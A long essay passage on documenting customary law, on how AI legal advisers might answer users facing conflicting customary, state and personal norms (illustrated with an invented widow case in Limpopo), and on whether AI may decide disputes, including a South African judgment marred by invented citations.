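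After the Second World War, lawyers tried to make better records of customary law. From 1959, Antony Allott led a project at London's School of Oriental and African Studies to restate African customary law, and Eugene Cotran produced volumes on Kenyan marriage and succession in 1968 and 1969. These restatements were guides for judges, not statutes, but a judge with little time and no other source may treat a restatement as a statute.

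Tanzania shows the danger of going further. In 1963 its government declared a written version of customary law for patrilineal communities, under which a widow generally had no share of her husband's estate if he left relatives in his clan. Two widows whose in-laws had evicted them challenged the rules. In 2006 the High Court found the rules discriminatory but left them in force, and in 2015 a United Nations committee held that Tanzania had violated the women's rights. An independent African government had written these rules, so removing colonial officials from the process did not prevent the discrimination.

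### Nigeria's proposed code and Namibia's self-stated laws

Nigeria has more than 250 ethnic groups, and customs vary from place to place even within a group. In *The Paradigm Shift in the Handling of Customary Law Cases in Nigeria*, Ubanyionwu proposes that committees of lawyers, traditional leaders and community representatives document and standardise these customs. AI systems could then search these records, help judges decide similar cases consistently and give legal information to people far from a court. Traditional leaders would receive training and continue to interpret culturally sensitive matters. Ubanyionwu acknowledges that such uses of AI remain largely theoretical, that many villages lack electricity and internet access, and that AI could oversimplify custom or reduce the role of traditional authorities.

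The proposal combines documenting custom with standardising it, and the two are better kept apart. Documenting custom preserves what people say, and AI could help by transcribing and translating recordings of elders, widows and younger relatives. Standardising it means choosing between their accounts. If three Igbo towns treat a widow's house in three different ways, a uniform rule misstates the custom of at least two of them. Ubanyionwu wants standardisation so that judgments become more consistent and predictable. Natal's commission also wanted uniform decisions in 1852, but its reason was that it thought the colony could not govern Africans effectively without them. Courts are not being inconsistent, however, when they reach different results because their towns have different customs. A database could give each court the rule for its own town without a national code.

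The committees raise Chanock's problem again. Ubanyionwu would consult communities widely but does not reserve committee places for women or young people. If the traditional leaders on a committee speak for everyone else, the AI will reproduce their account with the added authority of a national project.

Namibia gives communities more control over how their law is written down. A law passed in 2000 requires each traditional authority to ascertain its community's customary law after consulting the members. Under an approach called self-statement, the community decides which rules to write down and in what words, and it can amend them later. The University of Namibia helped publish many of these texts in three volumes between 2010 and 2016, under the title *Customary Law Ascertained*. The texts are not presented as complete, so an AI that searches them would need to allow for rules they leave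 out.

Writing custom down can also spread a reform. In 1993 traditional leaders from the Owambo communities of northern Namibia agreed that relatives should not drive a widow off her land or make her pay to stay there. A widow with that rule on paper can show it to her in-laws and the headman, though she still needs the headman to enforce it. When a community writes down its own law, the text may mainly reflect the leaders' views if few members took part in the consultation.

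### The CARE principles

Once a community has written down its law, outsiders can copy it. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles for the use of data about Indigenous peoples. They apply to a record of custom roughly as follows:

| Principle | What it would mean for a record of custom |
|---|---|
| Collective benefit | The community gets something from the record, such as a tool that its members can use in a dispute |
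| Authority to control | The community decides who may collect, see and use the record |
| Responsibility | People who use the record answer to the community for what they do with it |
| Ethics | The rights and welfare of the people concerned come first, including when someone finds a new use for the data |

First Nations in Canada had already developed a related set of principles called OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession). Possession matters especially with AI because it is easier to stop a company from using recordings it has never held than to make it give them back.

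*IKTRACE* (Azin, Caudill and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of such control. Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station, refused to sell its recordings to companies and wrote its own licence for its language data. The Algonquian Dictionaries Project forbids unauthorised data mining, and once demanded that AI repositories delete material taken from it.

Their own project shows how much work remains after a community has agreed to take part. They and Inuit partners in Arctic Canada drew up nine categories of Indigenous knowledge, and the researchers used software to find matching passages in 417 research articles and reports. The partners wanted credit for individuals, such as an elder who coins a word in an endangered dialect, and a say in how others portray them. An expert who works closely with Indigenous communities checked a fifth of the names and terms that one tool found and accepted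 about 95% of them. This shows that the tool labelled the text well, but not that the articles described Inuit knowledge correctly. The communities have yet to validate the results.

### Who may change an entry?

Community control depends heavily on where the record is stored. If a company trains a model on the record, the community cannot simply delete an entry later, because the training has spread its influence across the model's internal numbers. Retraining the model without the entry is expensive, and methods for making a model forget are imperfect. A safer design keeps the record in a separate database that the community runs:

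1. A user asks a question, and the system finds out which community, place and date it concerns.
2. The database checks what this user may see.
3. It sends the model every relevant account that the user may see, with the speakers' positions and the dates.
4. The model answers from those accounts and points out where they disagree.

If the community withdraws an entry, later searches won't find it, but copies people have already made will remain. Blycha, Myint and colleagues propose a way to attach enforceable terms to data in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). An owner would register the data, and software would check the legal conditions each time an AI system tried to use it. They designed this for organisations that deploy AI agents, and they list participants outside the framework as one of its limits. A clan in Kitgum would also need someone to run the registry and pay for it.

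The CARE principles leave open who acts for "the community", and the answer could decide Alice's case. If the clan's leaders control every entry, they can delete what the widows have said. One way to divide the powers would be this:

| Power | Who would hold it | Protection for others |
|---|---|---|
| Add an account | Any adult member, including people who married in or moved away | The entry gives the speaker's position, such as "the dead man's brother", but can withhold the name |
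| Correct an account | The person who gave it | The earlier version remains, and anyone who disagrees adds a separate account |
| Date an account | The person recording it | One date shows when the speaker gave it, and another shows the period it describes |
| Restrict access | The speaker for private facts; a body chosen by the members for sacred matters | Users learn that the system is withholding something |
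| Withdraw an account | The speaker, or that body if it gives reasons | A court can see a sealed copy when a dispute depends on it |

The sealed copy limits the community's control. Some Indigenous peoples would refuse to give a state court access to it, with good reason, given how colonial courts used such records. But without a limit like this, Alice's in-laws could persuade the clan's leaders, just before the hearing, to remove the one account that supports her.

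Keeping dissent also means storing the accounts themselves as well as a summary. The majority's eight-part description of Tsonga custom in Mayelane is useful, but a reader who has only that description cannot see how far the nine witnesses disagreed in their statements. A database that stored the Mazibuko evidence this way would have contained Dhlozi's claim, Kula's reply, the chief's reasons and the recent cases of twins who inherited, each with its date. An AI could then have told another surviving twin in the district that most people there now accepted the custom, but that the courts did not.

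## How should an AI adviser answer someone who lives under several norms?

Even an AI that had every account of a clan's custom, including who gave it and when, would still have to turn those accounts into an answer. Designers have roughly four ways to do this. The AI can apply one standard to everyone, follow the norms of the community the user names, list the options neutrally, or give layered advice that separates what the community expects, what the state enforces and what the user wants.

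### One standard, the user's community, or a list

A single standard gives a Tsonga woman the same protection as a Danish woman, and a company can test whether its model applies that standard. But if the standard is personal choice, which models already tend to favour in family matters, the advice can overlook what a woman could lose by her choice if she depends on her relatives for food and shelter.

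An AI adviser cannot simply follow the norms of the user's community, because, as *NORMCRAFT* (2026) points out, giving a model cultural knowledge does not determine which norms apply to a situation. In its example, a user asks about sunscreen, and a model supplied with cultural norms adds advice about clothing. Some users would welcome that advice, and others would wonder why it came up.

*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) tested whether six models, most of them small, would choose a custom or a personal preference in situations such as whether to take off one's shoes in a host's home. Mistral's model almost always chose the custom, even when both people in the story preferred to drop it. Llama and GPT-5.4 mini chose the preference more often. The country in the story shifted the models' choices by 7.8%, compared with 1% for age and 0.7% for gender. Models chose the custom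 more often in South Asian and Middle Eastern settings than in Western ones.

The researchers also put the dilemmas to people in five countries, who agreed with one another least when judging their own culture. The models often matched the majority's choice but were poor at predicting how divided people were, with a correlation of 0.24 at best. Most of the dilemmas concern etiquette, where less is at stake than in a dispute over a house. Still, a model that treats "South Asian" as a reason to follow custom favors one side of a question on which South Asians themselves disagree.

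A neutral list avoids that but is of little use. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) argues that advice assembled from many sources lacks the force any particular community would recognise, and that safety training may encourage models to hedge and validate. A widow who reads that she could talk to her in-laws, see a lawyer or seek emotional support has learned almost nothing. Mentioning several values also does not make a model neutral. In the tests by Rahman and Salam, 87.9% of the models' justifications referred to more than one cultural value, yet every model still picked the Nordic answer most often.

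### Three kinds of pluralism

Pluralistic alignment offers more exact versions of these designs. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways a model can be pluralistic. Suppose that seven in ten people in a district think a widow may keep the family house, and that ten widows ask a model about it:

| Kind | Definition | What the ten widows hear |
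|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | The model gives every reasonable answer | All ten hear both views |
| Steerable pluralism | The model answers faithfully from a given perspective, such as a culture or a school of thought | All ten hear what the model takes to be the Tsonga view |
| Distributional pluralism | The model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would | About seven hear that they may stay, and three that they must leave |

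Distributional pluralism is wrong for advice, since the three unlucky widows have the same claim as the others. Sorensen and colleagues propose it for simulating populations and piloting surveys, and they warn that such a model repeats harmful opinions as often as people hold them. An adviser can still use the distribution by telling every widow roughly how opinion is divided.

Steerable pluralism depends on the label used to steer the model. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that broad labels risk stereotyping, and the nine witnesses in Mayelane show how much people described as "Tsonga" can disagree. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that country, language, values and practices are not interchangeable proxies for culture, and that only evidence from members of a group can establish what they prefer. It also matters who steers the model, because a brother-in-law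 can tell it to answer as a Tsonga elder and then show the widow the result.

Overton pluralism, in which an adviser presents the range of reasonable answers, fits advice best. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. They call an answer correct if someone can verify it conclusively or if nearly everyone accepts it. If a widow asks whether her brother-in-law inherits under the statute, her question has a correct answer, and presenting it as one opinion among several would mislead her, a risk the paper calls false balance.

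One proposal is to find the reasonable answers by polling people and setting a minimum level of support. A high threshold would exclude the views of a small clan, or of its widows. Earlier systems combined several community-specific models and had another model summarise their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) simplifies training by teaching one small model to present the range of answers directly, but researchers still have to decide which answers belong in that range.

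*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) objects that all three kinds neglect power and social position. This neglect is a serious problem when the widow and her brother-in-law are in a dispute over a house. Both accounts may be reasonable, but he may have the keys, influence with the chief and the money for a lawyer. An answer that gives their views equal space without mentioning these advantages leaves out what she most needs to plan for.

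### Negotiated consensus and precedent

Another approach tries to find common ground between cultures. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, had models negotiate with each other as follows:

1. The researchers trained a separate model on World Values Survey answers from each of eight countries, including Iraq, Thailand, Denmark and the United States.
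2. Two of these models started from their own principles on a disputed topic.
3. In each round, a model proposed the principle that scored highest for staying close to its starting position, being close to the other side's position, and adding something new, weighted 5:5:2.
4. They stopped when neither could improve its score by changing its position alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

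The method scored 83.9% for how far each side accepted the result, against about 40% for two simpler kinds of discussion. Each model kept 56% of its original values, compared with 50%. The acceptance score is hard to interpret because the printed formula divides the final gap between the models by the initial gap, so a high score would mean that the models had barely moved closer. Zhang and colleagues presumably reported the share of the gap that had closed.

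Even the corrected formula produces a compromise that no Iraqi or Thai person agreed to. None of the eight countries is in sub-Saharan Africa or South Asia. The larger problem is that the widow and her brother-in-law belong to the same culture, so a compromise between two national averages does not address their dispute.

*Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo, 2024) instead proposes borrowing the legal method of precedent. A rule against vehicles in a park clearly excludes cars, but people have to decide about bicycles and ambulances case by case, and earlier decisions guide later ones. The paper also draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's observation that people can agree on a result for incompatible reasons. Users would choose a principle, a model would generate cases that apply it, and the users would mark the applications they accept. Developers could then look for cases on which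 people with different principles agree.

An elder and a women's rights lawyer might both say that a widow should stay in the house until the estate is settled. The elder might think that her husband's family owes her support, and the lawyer that she already owns half of the house. An adviser could act on their agreement without deciding whose reason is right. Caputo has not tested the proposal. Precedents can also be applied to the wrong community, as when a South African judge relied on evidence of Tsonga custom in a dispute about Swati and Bapedi marriages, so each case would need to be labelled with its community and date.

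### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the new version as organised around five values, including human agency and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI added defaults on supporting human agency and following relevant social norms.

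On autonomy, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". It also notes that the rules at the highest level now put more emphasis on "violating applicable laws". The red-line principles did not change, and in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) they begin with the statement that "human safety and human rights are paramount" to the company's mission.

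Anthropic instead wrote a constitution describing the character it wants its Claude models to have. Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, quotes Anthropic's hope that people from many ethical traditions would find Claude "nuanced, sensible, open-minded, and culturally savvy". Lawfare points out that many traditions put family or community before individual autonomy, and that Anthropic itself calls the framework "not fully neutral". *It’s a large improvement over how AI companies were training ethics* criticizes the constitution for never telling Claude to be good by the standards of the local culture and its laws, and for listing individual values such as privacy and self-determination.

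The list also includes the rule of law and legitimate authority, so the complaint is partly unfair. A general instruction to be good by local standards would also be open to Phillips and Narayan's objection, because it would favour whoever speaks for the family. Neither company's rules settle what to tell a widow when a relevant social norm, the applicable law and her own wishes all conflict. The rules are also statements of intent, and Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect its ideals.

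### A widow near Giyani

Tsakani is an invented user who lives near Giyani, in Limpopo. She writes that her husband died two months ago. They married under Tsonga custom in 2004 and never registered the marriage. His brother now claims the house. A woman she has never met has arrived with a small boy and says she married Tsakani's husband by custom in 2018. Tsakani has three children and wants to know what to do.

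The adviser needs to ask several things, beginning with her safety:

1. Is anyone threatening her or trying to make her leave, and can anyone else read her messages?
2. Who owned the house before the death, and is it on land that a chief allocated?
3. Did her husband leave a will, and did he, she or the other woman ever have a civil marriage?
4. Did he marry the other woman, or start to, before 2004, and did Tsakani ever agree to a second marriage?
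5. Who has the identity documents, the death certificate and any letter recording the lobolo?
6. Does the brother want to own the house, run the household or recover the cost of the funeral?
7. What matters most to her?

Asking all this at once would feel like filling in a form, so the adviser should ask about safety first and the rest as the conversation goes on. It should also tell her right away that, under section 26(3) of South Africa's constitution, nobody may evict her from her home without a court order, so she does not have to leave just because her brother-in-law tells her to.

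If there was no will and no earlier marriage, the layered answer would cover these points:

| Question | What the community may expect | What the state is likely to enforce | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is she his widow? | Relatives who negotiated lobolo and welcomed her will have treated her as his wife | The marriage is valid without registration if the families concluded it according to custom | Whether those relatives will now confirm it |
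| Is the other woman a widow too? | A husband tells his first wife before he marries again, but people disagree about whether she can stop him | A second marriage in 2018 needed Tsakani's consent, under Mayelane | Whether the other woman says that Tsakani agreed |
| Who gets the house? | The brother may become head of the household, with a duty to look after her and the children | She probably owns half of what the couple had and inherits from the other half | Whether the house belonged to her husband or to his parents |

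The adviser can fill in the middle column from statutes and judgments. It should tell her that the left-hand column is a guess about her village, and suggest people who would know, such as an older widow, her husband's aunt or whoever negotiated the lobolo.

She also needs to know what is at stake. Suppose the house and savings belonged to the couple, were worth R400,000 and were all in his name. The boy is his child, which makes four children, and the minimum inheritance for a widow is R250,000. The estate would then pass as follows:

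| Marriages that the authorities accept | Tsakani | The other woman | The four children together | The brother |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only Tsakani's | R400,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both, because Tsakani had consented | R300,000 | R100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the other woman's | 0 | R400,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | R400,000 | 0 |

The brother inherits nothing in any row, so his claim depends on showing that the house never belonged to Tsakani's husband. Her main risk is that she cannot prove her marriage. If she can't, she might still inherit as a permanent life partner, which the Constitutional Court made possible in Bwanya (2021). In the last row, that would probably give her R250,000 and leave R150,000 for the children. The boy's mother may fight harder once she learns that he would inherit nothing if Tsakani wins. He could still claim maintenance from the estate before anyone inherits.

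Several forums are open to her:

| Forum | What it can do | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family meeting | Agree on who lives in the house, and produce witnesses to her wedding | Little money, but perhaps several days | Relatives may press her to sign something |
| Chief's court | Hear the quarrel near home and in her own language | Usually low | The chief may favour her brother-in-law |
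| Master of the High Court | Appoint someone to manage the estate, and settle disputes about who was married | Transport, copies and waiting | Her brother-in-law may report the estate first and leave her out |
| High Court | Decide whether each marriage was valid | A lawyer, unless she qualifies for legal aid | An open break with the family, and years of delay |
| Magistrate, for a protection order | Order her brother-in-law to stop threatening her | No court fee | He may retaliate when he receives the order |

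An easily overlooked option is the Master, who can settle such a dispute under section 5 of the 2009 succession Act after a magistrate or traditional leader has held an inquiry. The section also requires attention to the family's interests and the equality of spouses. This process allows a traditional leader to contribute local knowledge without making the final decision. The High Court is far slower. In Mayelane, about four years passed between the husband's death and the final judgment.

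If she is in no immediate danger, the adviser could suggest that she copy her documents and keep them outside the house, report the estate, and then ask for a family meeting with her own relatives present. Reporting the estate is not an accusation, and it makes it harder for her brother-in-law to deal with the property alone. He may still take it as an attack, so she should decide beforehand where she and the children would sleep if he became violent. She should also decide whether to tell him about the report herself or let him hear of it from an official.

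### Two simpler answers

An adviser that considered only autonomy would tell Tsakani that her brother-in-law has no claim, that the second marriage is invalid, and that she should see a lawyer and need not attend any family meeting. Most of this is legally correct. But her marriage is unregistered, and the people best able to prove it are her in-laws. Modjadji Mayelane had the support of her husband's brother. If Tsakani begins by threatening her brother-in-law with a lawsuit, she may lose witnesses who could help her prove the marriage.

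An adviser that relied only on custom would tell her that the brother is now head of the household, that the elders should settle the matter, and that she should try to live in peace with the other woman. Her neighbours might say the same. She would go into the meeting without knowing that the state may treat her as the owner, or that her consent mattered in 2018. She could then agree to move out of a house that nobody could lawfully make her leave.

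Layered advice takes longer to read, gives the AI more chances to be wrong, and suits people who read well and have time. A spoken answer for someone who does not read should start with the one or two things to do this week and offer the rest later. No trial has shown that widows fare better with layered advice. The studies by Borah et al. and Zhang et al. measured what models wrote or chose, and no one acted on the output.

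### The brother, the elder and the girl

The brother may ask the same AI about the same house. It should give him the same account of the law that it gave Tsakani, including that he inherits nothing if there is a surviving wife or child. An AI cannot check who is typing, and if it gives everyone the same account, he would gain little by posing as the widow. He may also have fair concerns. He can claim reasonable funeral costs from the estate, and if his elderly parents built the house, they may need somewhere to live. The AI can help him with these, but not with keeping the estate secret from Tsakani or getting her to sign a paper she does not understand.

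An elder may instead want help reaching a fair settlement. Under Bhe, relatives can divide an estate by agreement as long as this does not disadvantage the children. The AI could suggest that the elder hear Tsakani separately, with someone she trusts beside her, and put the terms in writing. Tsakani might keep the house, for example, while the savings are used to repay the brother for the funeral and help with the boy's schooling. If the elder asks whether the other woman was "really" married, the AI should explain the general rule and recommend hearing from her, in line with the limit that Vishwa Lochan Madan set on fatwas.

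Suppose a girl of sixteen writes that her parents have accepted lobolo from a man of forty and that he is coming for her on Saturday. Because she has so little time, the AI should skip explaining what each set of norms requires and tell her that she can refuse, that a customary marriage needs her consent and normally requires both spouses to be at least eighteen, and that taking her by force is a crime. It should ask whether she is safe now and whether anyone checks her phone. Then it should help her reach Childline, a social worker, the police or an adult she trusts, and give her a second contact in case the first sends her home.

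She may be afraid for her mother, or of never seeing her family again, and the AI should take that fear seriously without suggesting that she therefore owes her family the marriage. But offering a hotline to an adult who welcomes a match her parents have found would be insulting, so the AI has to find out whether the person asking is free to say no.

### Limits that do not depend on custom

These cases suggest four limits for an AI adviser, whatever the custom:

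1. It does not help anyone use violence, threats, confinement or the seizure of documents to force a person into a marriage or out of a home.
2. It does not help marry off a child, or bargain away a child's shelter or inheritance.
3. It does not hide from users what the state would enforce or where else they could go, even if a chief, a religious body or a ministry runs the service.
4. It does not pass on what one person has told it to the other side of a dispute.

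The list leaves out equality because an adviser that refused to discuss unequal norms could not help people who live with them. Once Tsakani knows her position, she may decide to let her brother-in-law have the house to keep the peace. An adviser can tell her it thinks this is unwise and still help her give up her own share, but she cannot give up her children's.

Critics could fairly object that even this short list imposes liberal values on people who never chose them. The objection is weakest for the limits on coercion and children. Even Kukathas would annul a forced marriage if the woman appealed to the state, and Colombia's Constitutional Court believed that different cultures agree on forbidding torture and slavery.

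Customs often have their own limits, too. In *Jezile* (2015), a man convicted of trafficking and raping a fourteen-year-old girl relied on *ukuthwala*, a custom in which a suitor carries off a bride. The Western Cape High Court rejected the defence after experts explained that the traditional practice requires the bride's consent and is meant to get reluctant parents to negotiate.

The duty to tell people about other forums is harder to defend as one that every tradition could accept. A strict religious family could say that an AI which keeps telling its daughters where else they could go is working against the family. The duty assumes that people should be able to find out where they stand, and not every tradition shares that view. But staying silent would not be neutral either, because Tsakani's brother-in-law has the advantage if she does not know about the Master. A community that claims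 authority because its members choose to stay also has little reason to object when they learn that they could leave. The AI can partly accommodate the family by giving the information only when a decision depends on it, and without urging anyone to leave.

Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, want Anthropic to base its ethical terms on human rights law, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. This would give the limits a source other than a company's own opinion. The Declaration requires the free and full consent of both spouses, which supports the limit on forced marriage. But it also gives spouses equal rights during marriage, so an adviser that enforced all of it would have to refuse to help with many customs that these four limits allow.

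An AI adviser also should not rely on state law to set the limits on what it will help with. If a statute lets a girl marry at fifteen with her parents' consent, the AI should describe that statute accurately to her father but decline to help him arrange the wedding.

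## May an AI decide or mediate a customary dispute?

Tsakani can ask someone else if an AI adviser gets her village's custom wrong, but if an AI decided who keeps her house, she would have to obey or appeal. In July 2026, a South African judge hearing a dispute about where two children should go to school considered whether a machine may make a court's decision.

### Twelve wrong citations

In November 2025 a divorced father asked the High Court in Johannesburg to move his children from a private school to a cheaper one. An acting judge refused. In March 2026 the judge ordered that the children stay at the private school while the father tried to appeal.

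The father's lawyers then checked the authorities in the March judgment. The appeal ruling, the Johannesburg High Court's *FJL v TGO* (2026), records that both sides agreed on 11 errors, though its table lists 12. Some errors were wrong references to real cases, and others were quotations from real cases that included passages from elsewhere. The acting judge also cited a case that does not exist, "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA", in five paragraphs.

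Three judges dismissed the father's appeal on 31 July 2026. Two thought the order was correct and declined to discuss AI. The third, Judge Ingrid Opperman, reconsidered the question using real law and also upheld the order. She thought AI was the most plausible source of the invented case but did not find that the acting judge had used it, because nobody had yet heard his explanation. She referred him to the Legal Practice Council, which disciplines lawyers. It is unclear whether the disciplinary process for judges covers acting judges (Broughton, 2026, *Acting Judge Told to Explain Possible Ai 'Hallucinations' in Judgment*).

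Opperman added that if "the true decision maker was a machine", she would have found a breach of section 34 of the constitution. That section entitles people to have their legal disputes decided fairly and in public by a court or, in suitable cases, another independent body. Her statement does not bind later courts, because it concerned facts she had not found and the other two judges did not join it.

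Wrong references alone are weak evidence that a judge used AI. Opperman's own judgment dates one case, Incubeta, to 2014 in one place and 2024 in another, which looks like an ordinary slip. An invented case that appears in five paragraphs is much harder to explain as a slip.

*The right to a human judge*, by the law firm Webber Wentzel, argues that section 34 guarantees a human judge, since the constitution provides for appointing a qualified "woman or man" who takes an oath. But a litigant could hardly ever prove a breach, because judges' drafts are confidential and courts presume that judges honour their oath.

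India's Supreme Court had taken a stricter approach on 2 July 2026, in a case that Opperman discusses. It held that a decision based on invented precedents is no decision at all, even if the precedents did not affect the result. That rule would have invalidated the order about the children's school, although three judges found the order correct. The rule gives judges a strong reason to check their sources, but a family with a good case may have to start again.

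Law is much harder to check when its source is custom. Opperman reasoned that law has to be verifiable, so that others can "find it and check it". A librarian could confirm the errors in the school case, but if an AI had invented a Swati rule about first wives, someone would have had to ask Swati families, and the losing party might not have been able to pay for that.

The problem may be worse in lower forums, where people often appear without lawyers. *Labour Court Slams CCMA Commissioner for Relying On AI Hallucination* (Broughton, 2026) reports that a commissioner in South Africa's labour dispute service relied on a judgment that did not exist. The Labour Court found his ruling void for a different reason: the employer was legally protected from such claims.

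### What the current rules allow

South Africa's judiciary has drafted an AI policy. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *South Africa* (2026), the draft bars AI from evaluating evidence, judging whether a witness is credible, interpreting or applying the law, and producing substantive legal reasoning. AI may summarise, transcribe and translate if a person checks the output. If AI contributes materially to a judgment, the judge must disclose that and name the tool. The judiciary was still finalising the draft in October, according to Mawson's *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* (2026).

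The government's separate national AI policy is also late. The minister withdrew a draft earlier in 2026 because it cited sources that did not exist. Van Rooyen (2026) reports in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* that a new draft should reach cabinet by March 2027.

The most detailed rules come from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. Its commission on the efficiency of justice, CEPEJ, adopted the *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* in December 2025. Under these guidelines, judges should not delegate decisions, legal reasoning or the assessment of evidence to AI, and parties have a right to know which parts of a ruling AI helped produce.

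UNESCO's guidelines for AI in courts set out 15 principles and emphasize human oversight, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals*. The EU's AI Act classifies tools that help judges research and apply the law as high-risk, so their makers and users will have extra duties. Lawmakers have postponed those duties by sixteen months, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. National regulators will supervise AI used in the administration of justice, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. Morocco's judicial council has also issued rules, as Whitehead (2026) reports in *Morocco's Judiciary Issues AI Rules*.

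| Rules | May AI decide a case? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa's draft judicial policy | No | Still a draft in October 2026 |
| Council of Europe guidelines | No, and everyone should have access to a human judge | Adopted in December 2025 as guidance |
| UNESCO guidelines | Humans should keep oversight | Launched in December 2025; South Africa had not implemented them by April 2026 |
| EU AI Act | It regulates tools that assist judges as high-risk | Main duties start on 2 December 2027 |
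| Morocco's guidelines | No, but it may help with research and preparation | Reported on 4 December 2026 |

None of these rules was written mainly with custom in mind. This matters under the South African draft, which lets AI summarise documents but not interpret the law. In Mayelane, the majority decided the case on its own summary of nine witnesses' affidavits. A clerk who asked an AI to summarise those affidavits would seem to be using it for a support task, yet the summary could settle what the law is.

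The Council of Europe guidelines would also keep AI out of most of Tsakani's case. They limit AI to technical support in matters that affect fundamental rights or children. They suggest trying more ambitious uses on small claims where all the evidence is in documents, but evidence of custom is mostly what people remember and are willing to say.

CEPEJ justifies these limits partly on the grounds that generative AI does not understand truth and handles new rules poorly, a reason that may become less convincing as models improve. It would also leave constitutional questions to people even if AI became good at them, because these questions affect how citizens have chosen to govern themselves. A clan or an Indigenous nation could make the same argument about its own law.

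### Is a correct prediction a decision?

Suppose an AI had studied every dispute that the elders of Alice's clan had settled, and could predict their rulings almost perfectly. A defender of customary authority could still deny that its answer was a decision:

1. A norm is customary because members practise and accept it.
2. When recognised people settle a dispute, they take part in that practice. They may apply the norm, soften it for one family or begin to change it.
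3. The parties accept the result partly because of who reached it. Those people listened to the relatives and will have to live beside both sides afterwards.
4. The hearing itself can repair relations, for example through an apology or a promise that a brother makes in front of witnesses.
5. A prediction only reports what the elders would probably do. The AI has no standing to change the norm and does not have to live with the result.
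6. A correct prediction is therefore not a decision.

The second step is the most convincing. An AI trained on Valoyi successions up to 1995 would have predicted a male chief every time. If the Valoyi had let it decide who became chief, they would have had no occasion to resolve that Shilubana should succeed. Even an AI with a perfect record could have stopped the community from changing its law.

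Prediction is more useful to people who want advice. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, in *The Path of the Law* (1897), described law as prophecies of what courts will do. Tsakani needs to know what the Master of the High Court is likely to do, but the official who has to rule on her claim cannot settle it by predicting his own ruling.

The third and fourth steps depend more on the facts. A process run by recognised people may restore nothing, as the failed mediations in Alice's clan show.

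Some customs have also let something other than a person decide a dispute. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard described in *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937) how the Azande of central Africa settled accusations of adultery by giving poison to a fowl. Whether the bird lived or died decided the case, and the verdict of the prince's oracle was final. The oracle mainly established facts, such as who had slept with whom, and did not rule on the norm itself. But it had authority because people accepted it. If a community came to accept an AI in the same way, the third step would count in the AI's favour.

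A magistrate from outside the village has no customary standing, but people still have to obey her because the state enforces her orders. A state could enforce an AI's ruling in the same way. The argument from customary authority shows that such a ruling would not be the community's own and that a court should not present it as such, but not that it could never bind anyone. An objection to the state using a machine at all must rest on something else, such as section 34.

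### Cost, bias and consistency

An AI could cost far less than any human forum and reach people who live far from a court. An imperfect ruling next week might be worth more to Alice than a better one after her children have grown up.

Elders can also be biased. The council at Santa Clara Pueblo had the power to judge its own membership rule, and Tsakani's chief may be her brother-in-law's friend. An AI has no personal ties in the village, but it could learn the elders' bias from their rulings. Suppose the elders sided with the husband's family over the widow in 70 of 100 disputes with similar written records. An AI that always chose the most likely ruling would be more consistent, but it would side with the family in all 100, including the 30 that the widows had won.

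Some of those 30 may have won for reasons nobody wrote down, such as years of nursing a mother-in-law. The designers could correct the bias by training the AI to treat widows equally. That might be right, but they would then be reforming the clan's norm themselves.

Evidence from courts does not yet show whether AI would do better than people. CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) lists 176 digital tools, mostly in Europe. CEPEJ had no reports of any tool that decides cases without human supervision. AI is reportedly making legal work faster, but CEPEJ found no evidence that it makes justice fairer or decisions more accurate.

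The remaining reply to the argument from customary authority appeals to the parties' consent. Two companies may ask a retired judge or an engineer to settle their dispute and agree to accept the decision, so perhaps a widow and her in-laws may choose an AI.

### Ontario's test of consent

In Ontario, the Arbitration Act of 1991 let people choose almost anyone to settle a dispute under almost any rules, and courts would enforce the result. Rabbinical courts and some Muslim bodies had been settling family disputes this way with little public attention. In 2003 Syed Mumtaz Ali, a retired lawyer, announced an institute that would arbitrate by Islamic law, and suggested that good Muslims had a duty to use it. The Canadian Council of Muslim Women and other groups objected that many women would not feel free to refuse.

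The government asked Marion Boyd, a former attorney general who had also been minister for women's issues, to review the question. In *Dispute Resolution in Family Law* (2004), Boyd found no evidence that family arbitration systematically discriminated against women. This was weak reassurance, because arbitrators did not have to publish their awards. Boyd recommended that religious arbitration continue with stronger safeguards, including these:

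- The arbitrator would screen each party separately for violence and pressure.
- Each party would get independent legal advice or expressly decline it.
- A religious arbitrator would give the parties a written statement of the principles that applied.
- The arbitrator would keep records and give a written decision.
- A court could set aside an award that was unconscionable or against a child's interests.

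After protests in Canada and Europe, Premier Dalton McGuinty rejected religious arbitration in September 2005, promising "one law for all Ontarians". Under 2006 legislation, courts enforce a family award only if the arbitrator applied the law of Ontario or another Canadian jurisdiction. The parties must agree to arbitrate after the dispute has begun, and each must first have independent legal advice.

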